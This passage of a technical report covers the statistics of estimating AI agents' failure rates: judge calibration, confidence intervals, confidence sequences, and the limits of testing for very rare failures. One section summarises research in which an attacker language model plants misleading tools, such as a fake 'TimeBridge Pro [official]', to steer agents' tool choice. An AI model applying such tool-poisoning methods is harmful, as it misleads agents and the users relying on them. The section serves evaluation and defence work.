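Metrologists usually double the total to get a range with roughly 95% confidence. Here that range is zero to about 1.1%, though doubling is crude for a rate so close to zero.

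Increasing the number of test replies from 10,000 to 100,000 would reduce the total only from 0.40 to 0.38, while calibrating on four times as many replies would reduce it to 0.28. Lee and colleagues make the general point that the uncertainty from the judge's calibration remains however many cases the judge marks.

Based on this budget, the judge may not be worth using in this way. If people read 1,200 random replies from the agent, as many as in the calibration set, the sampling uncertainty would be about 0.16 points. With the judge and the 10,000 tests, the uncertainty is 0.34 points, even before including the doubt about wording. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared seven language-model judges with human votes on chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make calibrating it a better use of the human labels than estimating the rate directly from them.

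A better plan is to have people check the replies that the judge flags. If reviewers read the 130 flagged replies, they should confirm about 30 failures. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 95% gives 32 failures, or 0.32% again, but with an uncertainty of about 0.06 percentage points if the reviewers make no mistakes. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, and running more tests reduces the uncertainty again. The estimate now depends mainly on how many failures the judge missed. If the judge's real sensitivity were 22%, the share of problem patterns that the gate for the coffee orders caught in one batch, the 30 confirmed failures would imply about 136 in total.

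The target for property (b) is much lower, at 1 in 100,000. To correct for a judge with 99% specificity and keep the uncertainty to half that target, the operator would need people to label about 400 million harmless replies. Reviewing only the replies the judge flags is more feasible, since a million test replies would produce about 10,000 false alarms. But a reviewer who wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000 would add ten "failures", as many as the target allows.

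### Wording and the choice of judge

The 0.20 points for wording are an assumption that the operator would have to check, because the effect varies widely. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool calls, found that small changes in wording moved agreement with the correct verdicts by 1 to 5 points. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), asking the judge for only a label lowered the overall score by about 4 points. Repeating an identical evaluation moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. Individual verdicts can therefore be unstable even when the overall score barely changes, which matters to an operator who wants to act on single conversations.

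Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured several sources of error at once, using 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same wording. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

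A rewording belongs in the budget only if it keeps the same criteria. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes a paraphrase from a change that adds a criterion, which creates a different instrument. If the operator adds "count rude replies as harmful" to the judge's instructions, the measurand changes, so averaging the old and new results would make no sense.

### Verdicts that have no size

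Metrology developed around quantities such as length and mass, and a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is not a quantity. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology classes such categories as nominal properties, which have no magnitude. It states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties" and refers to their "examination" instead. The GUM has little to offer for them either, because a standard deviation requires distances between values, and "harmful" and "harmless" have no distance between them.

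Bilson and colleagues propose to express the uncertainty of a classification as a probability for each category, for example 90% harmful and 10% harmless. One number can summarise these probabilities, such as information entropy, scaled so that it is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For 90% and 10% it is 0.47. The probabilities should reflect uncertainty about the training data, the choice of model, its fitted parameters and the new input, as well as cases in which the input does not settle the category. Later calculations can use the probabilities as they would use the uncertainty of a measured length. The framework was developed for uses such as classifying land cover from satellite data, but it would suit a judge that gives probabilities. The operator would still have to check that about 90% of the replies marked "90% harmful" are harmful.

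Metrologists disagree about whether assigning something to a category counts as measurement. Publications from the national institutes of the United States and New Zealand use "measurement" for categories as well. The committee responsible for the vocabulary has discussed a chapter on nominal properties, and a new draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for voting from April to July. The dispute has a limited effect on the refund agent, because its failure rate is a proportion. The GUM's rules apply to that number even though each verdict behind it is only a category.

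### Whether capability or honesty is a quantity

Under the representational theory of measurement, a statement such as "this agent scores 87 for honesty" is meaningful only if relations between the scores match relations between the agents. Length meets this condition because we can compare rods by laying them side by side and add their lengths by laying them end to end. Honesty scores would require at least a consistent ordering of agents by honesty. If agent A lies less than agent B about refunds but more about delivery dates, their order depends on the weight given to each topic, so a single score would partly reflect the choice of weights.

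Attributes such as capability and alignment overlap or lack clear definitions, AI systems change, and their behaviour depends on context, so the basis for even ranking systems on these attributes can be weak. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) acknowledges these difficulties but calls for a formal theory that combines metrology with psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits. Like these attributes, intelligence cannot be observed directly, so psychologists infer it from answers to many questions, using models that can turn out to fit badly.

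In the simplest such model, named after Georg Rasch, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. An extended version also subtracts the rater's severity, and Sunkavalli used it to separate the effect of harsh judges from that of weak essays. If the model holds, easy and hard questions should rank the same people in the same order, apart from chance, and researchers can check whether they do. The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that even a good fit does not prove that the trait is a quantity, and that psychologists mostly assume it is one without testing the assumption.

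The case for psychometric methods is stronger for capability than for honesty. Many capability tasks have an answer key, and a system that solves the hard tasks usually solves the easy ones. For honesty, the operator could not even calibrate the judge, because measuring its sensitivity to deception would require a set of replies known to be deceptive. Labelling those replies would require the definition that property (c) lacks.

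### What measurement institutes do now

National measurement institutes have begun to work on these problems. In its pilot evaluation, NIST named a "target construct", the concept a test is meant to measure. It combined annotators' verdicts with users' impressions into scores from 0 to 10, and listed methods for carrying uncertainty through to those scores as future work.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the plan for AITE, a testing programme in which outside organisations supply data and tasks and developers submit models. The models have no access to the data before the test, which removes one threat to validity, that a model may have learned the answers in training. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. Published scores will include their uncertainty. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that nobody should expect similar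 results on new data and tasks. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design their own assessments around the concepts they want to measure.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) runs a new Centre for AI Measurement, whose remit includes methods for defining what a test measures (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). The government is paying £10.5 million for it, excluding tax, from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the contract notice on Find a Tender. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates measurement standards worldwide, held a forum with talks on certifying AI systems (BIPM, *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026*, 2026).

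No institute appears to have issued a reference standard for AI behaviour with a chain of traceability. Hidden tests allow two models to be compared on the same data, but NIST's plan does not mention a reference to which the scores could be traced. ISO 33406, a 2024 standard on reference materials with qualitative properties, could serve as a template. As Bilson and colleagues describe it, a producer who assigns a category by comparison with another reference should name that reference in the documentation. An institute could document a set of customer-service replies in the same way, publishing the review panel's guidelines, its verdicts and how often its members disagreed. Shops could then calibrate their judges on the same set. At present, each shop's rate of harmful replies can be traced only to its own review panel, so if one shop reports 0.3% and another 0.6%, the second may have stricter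 reviewers rather than a worse agent.

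## Estimating a failure rate from test results

Suppose the operator draws 2,000 requests at random from the conditions of use and runs the refund agent once on each. The review panel reads every reply and marks three as harmful. The observed failure rate is 0.15%, but another 2,000 requests might have produced one or seven harmful replies. Even if the panel's verdicts are all correct, the operator has to work out which failure rates could plausibly have led to three failures.

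### The binomial model and the Clopper-Pearson interval

If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k failures in n tests is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. This binomial model assumes that the operator fixed n in advance, that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. The last assumption is weaker than it sounds. Some requests are much harder than others, but if the operator draws every request at random from the same mix, the chance of a failure before each draw is the same.

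The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson derived a confidence interval for the failure rate from this model in 1934. For 3 failures in 2,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 0.44%. At the upper end, the probability of three or fewer failures would be 2.5%, and at the lower end, the probability of three or more would be 2.5%. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(3, 2000).proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")` computes the interval. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

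At a million requests a month, the interval means about 300 to 4,400 harmful replies. Even the lower end is 30 times the target for property (b), so three failures are strong evidence that the agent misses the target. An operator who needs only an upper bound can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that side, which gives a bound of 0.39%, but should choose between the interval and the single bound before seeing the results.

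### Where the normal approximation misleads

Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution. It is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n] with the observed rate in place of p. For the refund agent, it runs from −0.02% to 0.32%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. When a test finds no failures, both ends of the interval are zero.

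A larger sample does not reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 tests, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. One failure in 591 tests gives an upper limit of 0.5006%, just above the true rate, while one failure in 592 gives 0.4997%, just below it. Exactly one failure occurs about 15% of the time, which accounts for the drop.

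The table compares four 95% intervals for the refund agent. The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 0.15%.

| Method | 3 failures in 2,000 tests | Contains a true rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.02% to 0.32% | 80% of the time |
| Wilson | 0.05% to 0.44% | 97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 0.44% | 97% |
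| Clopper-Pearson | 0.03% to 0.44% | 99% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. That is reasonable for accuracy scores, but when failures are rare, a 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If the refund agent's true failure rate were just under 0.0088%, a Wilson interval from 2,000 tests would contain it only about 84% of the time. For a safety claim, Clopper-Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage probably justifies the extra width.

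### Related test cases

Drawing 2,000 separate requests is often impractical. Suppose the shop's staff instead write 200 scenarios, such as a customer who has lost a receipt, and ten variations of each. An agent that mishandles one variation is likely to mishandle others in the same scenario, so the 2,000 tests provide less information than 2,000 independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests per scenario and r is the correlation between results in the same scenario. An r of 0 means the variations are effectively independent, and an r of 1 means the agent passes or fails all ten together. With r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 tests give about as much information as 540 independent ones. A common method for surveys puts the reduced numbers, here 0.81 failures in 540 tests, into the Clopper-Pearson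 formula, which gives an interval from about 0.002% to nearly 1%.

Writing more variations would not help much. With r = 0.3, 200 scenarios are equivalent to at most 667 independent tests, however many variations each has.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied this and several other standard methods to language model tests, where developers had usually reported scores without error bars. Miller estimated the correlations from the test results. Accounting for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, so its questions gave as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%.

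The correlation varies even more widely between types of test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 for a small model on school mathematics problems made from templates, and about 0.04 for a typical system on software repairs from the same code repository. When 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score about half the time.

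Estimating the correlation from the test itself fails when there are few groups. Qiu tried a standard remedy, resampling whole groups from the same results. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. When the correlation came from earlier results instead, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time in the tests with grouped problems. The refund agent's operator has a similar problem, because three failures are too few to estimate r. Results from earlier versions would help, although the correlation can change between versions.

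### Repeated runs of the same request

Running each request several times creates another kind of group. Suppose the operator has n requests and runs each K times. Miller writes the variance of the average score as

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where x is the agent's average score on a request and σ² is the variance between runs of the same request. Repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

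The operator should therefore average the results for each request first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. If writing and running a new request takes no more work than repeating an old one, 2,000 different requests give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than 200 requests run ten times each. Repeats make more sense when requests take a lot of work to write, or when the operator wants to know whether the agent fails on a request every time or only occasionally.

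Setting the temperature to zero also removes most of the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it. In the same example, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples. In a second example, the average score changes from 67% to 75%. An operator who tests the refund agent at temperature zero and releases it at a higher temperature has measured its failure rate at a setting the released agent doesn't use.

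### The test set or the wider set of questions

With enough repeats, the operator could learn the agent's average failure rate on 200 particular requests almost exactly, but next month's customers will send different requests. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al., February 2026) calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy", and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions it stands for "generalized accuracy". The average score is the natural estimate of both, but only the interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for the choice of questions.

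In Miller's evenly spread example, with 200 questions and ten runs of each, the 95% margin is about ±1.8 percentage points for the fixed set and ±4.4 for the wider set. With one run per question, the usual formula gives ±6.9 points, which is valid for the wider set but nearly four times the ten-run margin for the fixed set.

Keller and colleagues compared these methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a relative of the Rasch model. The model is called "mixed" because it treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population and estimates other effects as fixed numbers.

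On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave much wider intervals than a method that used the repeated runs correctly. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula again gave the widest intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest, with the repeated-runs method in between. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set, so a buyer who sees only the first result could choose a model for an advantage that disappears on new questions.

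The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data. It also estimates how hard each question is. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. The refund agent's staff might similarly misjudge which requests are hard. However, a mixed model would add little to a test with three failures. Such a test would provide almost no information about the difficulty of individual requests, so the interval would depend mainly on the assumed distribution.

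### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version of the agent gives 20 harmful replies to 2,000 requests and the new version gives 12. If the versions had received separate sets of requests, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 21% of the time by chance, so the operator could conclude little about whether the new version is better.

If both versions received the same requests, the operator can compare them request by request. Suppose both failed on ten requests, only the old version failed on another ten, and only the new version failed on two. The ten shared failures don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the other 12 would split at least as unevenly as ten to two about 4% of the time. With this paired comparison, the same totals of 20 and 12 failures are fairly good evidence of an improvement.

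Pairing helps because the versions tend to score low on the same requests. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. For such a case, Miller calculates that a test would need 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time. This figure appears to be too high. Each version's scores have a variance of 1/12 in the example, so the paired difference also has a variance of 1/12, but Miller calculates 1/9. With 1/12, the formula gives 727 questions.

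For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the paired results, because the normal approximation again gave intervals that were too narrow.

### Many comparisons at once

An operator who checks 20 types of request, each with a 5% risk of a false conclusion, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false conclusion if the checks are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 3 failures in 2,000 tests for one type of request, this raises the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.59%. All 20 bounds then hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time.

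Choosing the best of many versions creates the same problem, and the final report often omits the rejected versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 0.3%, and the operator tests each on a separate set of 2,000 requests. The lowest of the 20 upper bounds will fall below the true rate about 29% of the time, even though each bound has a confidence level of at least 95%. The operator can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh requests and reporting only that result.

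The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings. It suits a search for weaknesses that somebody will then investigate, but a safety claim usually needs every bound to hold. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to the study's main tests and labelled the secondary ones exploratory. Dunnett's test corrects for comparing several systems with one baseline. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare four language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and found no evidence of a difference. This does not show that the models are equally good, which would require an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters.

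### Stopping when the result looks good

The operator may also watch the results arrive and stop at a favourable moment, which makes a false claim more likely. Suppose the operator wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1% when it is exactly 0.1%. The operator recalculates the one-sided 95% upper bound after every test and stops as soon as it falls below 0.1%. This happens after 2,995 tests if there have been no failures, after about 4,740 if there has been one, and later if there have been more. Within 11,000 tests, the operator will make the false claim about 13% of the time instead of 5%. If there were no limit on the number of tests, the operator would be certain to make it eventually.

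One solution is to fix the number of tests in advance. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true failure rate with a probability of at least 95%. The operator may then stop testing at any time, for any reason. Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed confidence sequences in the 1960s.

The idea is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against a proposed failure rate p, at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The 95% confidence sequence consists of every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. If the gambler spreads the money evenly over all alternative rates, this becomes a simple rule: after k failures in n tests, keep every p for which

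P(k) > 0.05 / (n + 1),

where P(k) is the binomial probability above.

For 3 failures in 2,000 tests, the resulting interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.87%, and its upper end is twice that of the Clopper-Pearson interval. It is this wide because the gambler spreads the money evenly, which puts most of it on implausibly high rates. If the gambler concentrates on low rates, using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 300, the interval is about 0.02% to 0.54%. The operator has to choose this distribution before the test. Allowing for early stopping then widens the interval only slightly, so a confidence sequence is a good default for any test that people will watch as it runs.

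### Certifying an agent's choice of tools

*Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the Clopper-Pearson method to agents under attack. The agents choose from a large collection of tools that outsiders can add to. A search program picks ten tools that seem to match the user's request, and a language model then reads their names and descriptions and chooses one.

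The attacker is another language model, which adds five misleading tools. One invented tool, "TimeBridge Pro [official]", was described as booking meeting rooms but did nothing. After the agent chooses, the attacker sees the result and writes new tools, for up to ten rounds. A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses acceptably in every round. Yeon and colleagues publish the attacker's prompts, settings and lists of persuasive words, which together define the distribution of attacks.

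One study tested how well an AI agent chooses tools under attack, running 1,000 trials for each kind of attack. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, it chose correctly in 180 trials against tools that merely looked attractive. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 20% on its success rate, or equivalently a lower bound of 80% on its failure rate. The upper bound on success was also 20% for attacks that crowded out good tools with near-copies, and between 65% and 75% for three other kinds. Without an attack, the agent chose correctly about 77% of the time.

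These certificates can only show that an agent is unsafe, because they put an upper bound on its success rate. A safety claim would need a lower bound, which is about 16% for the same 180 successes. An earlier version of the paper reported lower bounds, some close to zero. A lower bound close to zero can result from either poor performance or too few trials, whereas an upper bound of 20% shows that the agent performs badly.

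To check the judge, which was also a language model, two of the researchers marked 200 outcomes without seeing its verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the final human verdict on 186 outcomes, wrongly passed eight and wrongly failed six. Yeon and colleagues corrected for the wrong passes, which lowered the two 20% bounds to 18% and 15%. However, wrong fails matter more here because they can make an upper bound on success too low. For the attractive-looking tools, the judge wrongly failed one outcome in 40. A similar correction for this error would add 25 successes and raise the bound to about 23%. But one error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%, so the audit was too small to determine how large the correction should be.

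The bound also depends heavily on the assumed attacker. For the attractive-looking tools, it fell from 50% after one round to 20% after ten, and from 39% with one added tool to 9% with ten. A filter that removed near-copies raised the bound for the crowding attack from 20% to 45%, but the bound fell to 24% when the attacker knew about the filter. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker, such as one with access to the agent's internal workings, could lower the success rate further. The agents in the main experiments were open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

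For the refund agent, such a certificate would give a failure rate per series of attacks, not per customer request, so the operator would still have to estimate how often such a series occurs. It would also cover only the choice of tool, so an agent that correctly chose the refund tool but paid the wrong customer would count as a success.

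## Showing that failures are very rare

An agent with a failure rate of p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean record is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 5%. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After ten tests without a failure, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 25.9%. After 3,000, both give 0.1%.

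| Upper bound to support, at 95% confidence | Clean record needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 2,995 tests | 2 hours of the refund agent's traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 requests | 299,572 tests | 9 days of its traffic |
| 1 in a million requests | 3 million tests | 3 months of its traffic |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one copy of a system |

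The operator could run 300,000 test requests quickly, because many copies of the agent can work in parallel, but judging the replies at a minute each would take one person nearly three years. For the agent to have a 90% chance of passing with no harmful replies, its true rate of harmful replies would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million, far lower than the target. If the operator wants to allow one harmful reply, the test needs 474,000 requests.

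### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument about the last row of the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

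Some engineers hoped to save time by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a failure-free record from before the repair is weaker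 evidence about the repaired program.

They also give a rule for a system that has never failed. Without other information, a system that has run for t hours has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, a system must therefore first run for a billion hours of testing without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

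Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. The refund agent is in a similar position, because its target applies to requests rather than hours. But they add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. This is also the main obstacle for the refund agent.

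Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Counting driverless miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of showing it would require about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the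 same fleet.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, while the 100-car fleet would cover about 0.4 million. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

This is still not enough to settle the question about deaths. With no deaths in 270 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure. One death would raise it to 1.76. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately on its safety data page, explaining that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate is also an awkward benchmark, because it counts a death in a two-car crash against the miles of both cars, while a fleet's record would count it against only the fleet's miles.

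The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures for 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 50. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is probably at least 82% if the figure of 50 is right. That figure comes from police reports and excludes freeways. Waymo adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also pools the results of all its software versions, so the reduction may not hold for the latest one.

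Large improvements take much less driving to demonstrate than small ones. If the death rate with driverless cars were a tenth of the human rate, 435 million miles of driving would have about a 92% chance of showing that it was lower. Waymo could reach that distance in 2027. Kalra and Paddock were still right that test-driving could not supply this evidence before release. Waymo collected it on public streets, where passengers and other road users were exposed to any remaining risk.

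### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds rule is for an observer who knows nothing else about the system. In their general formula, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where a and b describe the observer's prior belief. If a = 1, then b has the same effect as b extra hours of clean running, or b extra clean tests for a system that handles requests. After n clean tests, the credence that the failure rate is below p is then about 1 − e^(−(b + n)p).

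Suppose three operators each see the refund agent pass 30,000 tests, a tenth of the number in the table. Their credences that it meets the target of 1 in 100,000 are:

| Prior belief, as a number of clean tests (b) | Credence before the test | Credence after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 0% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 73% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 96% |

The differences between the operators come almost entirely from what they believed before testing. An operator reaches 95% only when b and the number of tests add up to about 300,000, so one who runs only 30,000 tests needs other evidence equivalent to about 270,000 tests.

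Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual sources of evidence can provide so much. One source is the developer's record. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and the observer had no prior opinion about the process, the probability that the next one will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. Using this figure requires first showing that the ten met their targets and that the new product is similar enough to be grouped with them. Separately written programs that check one another can't safely be assumed to fail independently, because they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

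The refund agent's operator may have a record of several million requests handled by the previous version, many more than any test includes. But if the new version uses a different language model, nobody knows how much of that record still applies.

### The worst prior that fits

Even with good evidence, an operator can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two stated beliefs. The analyst then uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with these beliefs.

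Suppose the operator is 90% sure, before testing, that the refund agent's rate of harmful replies is at most 1 in a million, and has no view about the other 10%. The claim is that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in a million, because any lower rate would make a clean test slightly more probable. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 100,000. There the claim is false, but the agent is still as likely as possible to pass. After n clean tests, the credence in the claim is at least

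0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ].

For 3,000 tests this is 90.2%, so the tests have added almost nothing. For 100,000 tests it is 95.7%. The operator reaches 95% after about 83,000 clean tests, compared with 300,000 without the prior belief. An operator who started at 70% would need 233,000, and one who started at 50%, 327,000.

Choosing the worst prior makes a large difference. An exponential distribution, like the one behind the previous table, could also express the belief that the rate is 90% likely to be at most 1 in a million. But even before any testing, it would give a probability of only one in ten billion that the rate exceeds 1 in 100,000. That near-certainty would come entirely from the shape of the curve, for which the operator has no evidence.

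Bloomfield and Rushby apply the method to conventional software, starting from a stronger belief. They write that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Under the worst prior, the probability of those further 10n hours without failure is about 96%, compared with 9% under the even-odds formula. However, a system without faults never fails, so the engineers' initial confidence already implied a probability of at least 95% before any testing.

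They combine this with "bootstrapping", where a manufacturer seeks confidence for only one period at a time. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 failure-free test hours may be enough to begin. A first year without failures then supports the second year, when more aircraft are flying. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs a justified prior belief. They also acknowledge that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider that risk acceptable.

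For aircraft software, the 95% comes from examining the design in detail, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for a learned model. An operator could perhaps justify such a belief about a program as short as the payment gate. For the refund agent's replies, even the 90% in the example would need evidence that the operator probably doesn't have.

### A certificate from a fitted curve

Levy and Perl propose a certification procedure. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the certificate covers, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. In the second, the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays within the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals.

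RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one input at a time. For a picture of a pedestrian, it creates many slightly altered copies, runs the network on them, and records for each one the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, RoMA rescales them and repeats the test. It then uses the fitted normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's confidence would cross a chosen threshold.

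This last step can produce a very small probability from a small sample. Suppose that in 1,000 altered pictures the wrong answer's confidence averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about one billionth of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. Without the curve, 1,000 samples with no failures support an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of failure.

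The factor of three million between these figures depends on the curve still fitting far beyond the observed scores. Suppose one alteration in 10,000, perhaps a particular angle of glare, makes the network miss the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such case about 90% of the time. The sampled scores could then pass the test for normality, and RoMA would estimate the failure rate at one in a billion when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

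The evidence cited for RoMA's accuracy comes from much higher failure rates. On small aircraft-collision networks, where an exact count was possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. For a language model given text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs were safe; the exact figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

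Language models' scores often fail the normality test as well, and Levy and Perl say that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The developer can narrow the range of variations until the scores pass the test, or count every case, which is feasible only for small problems.

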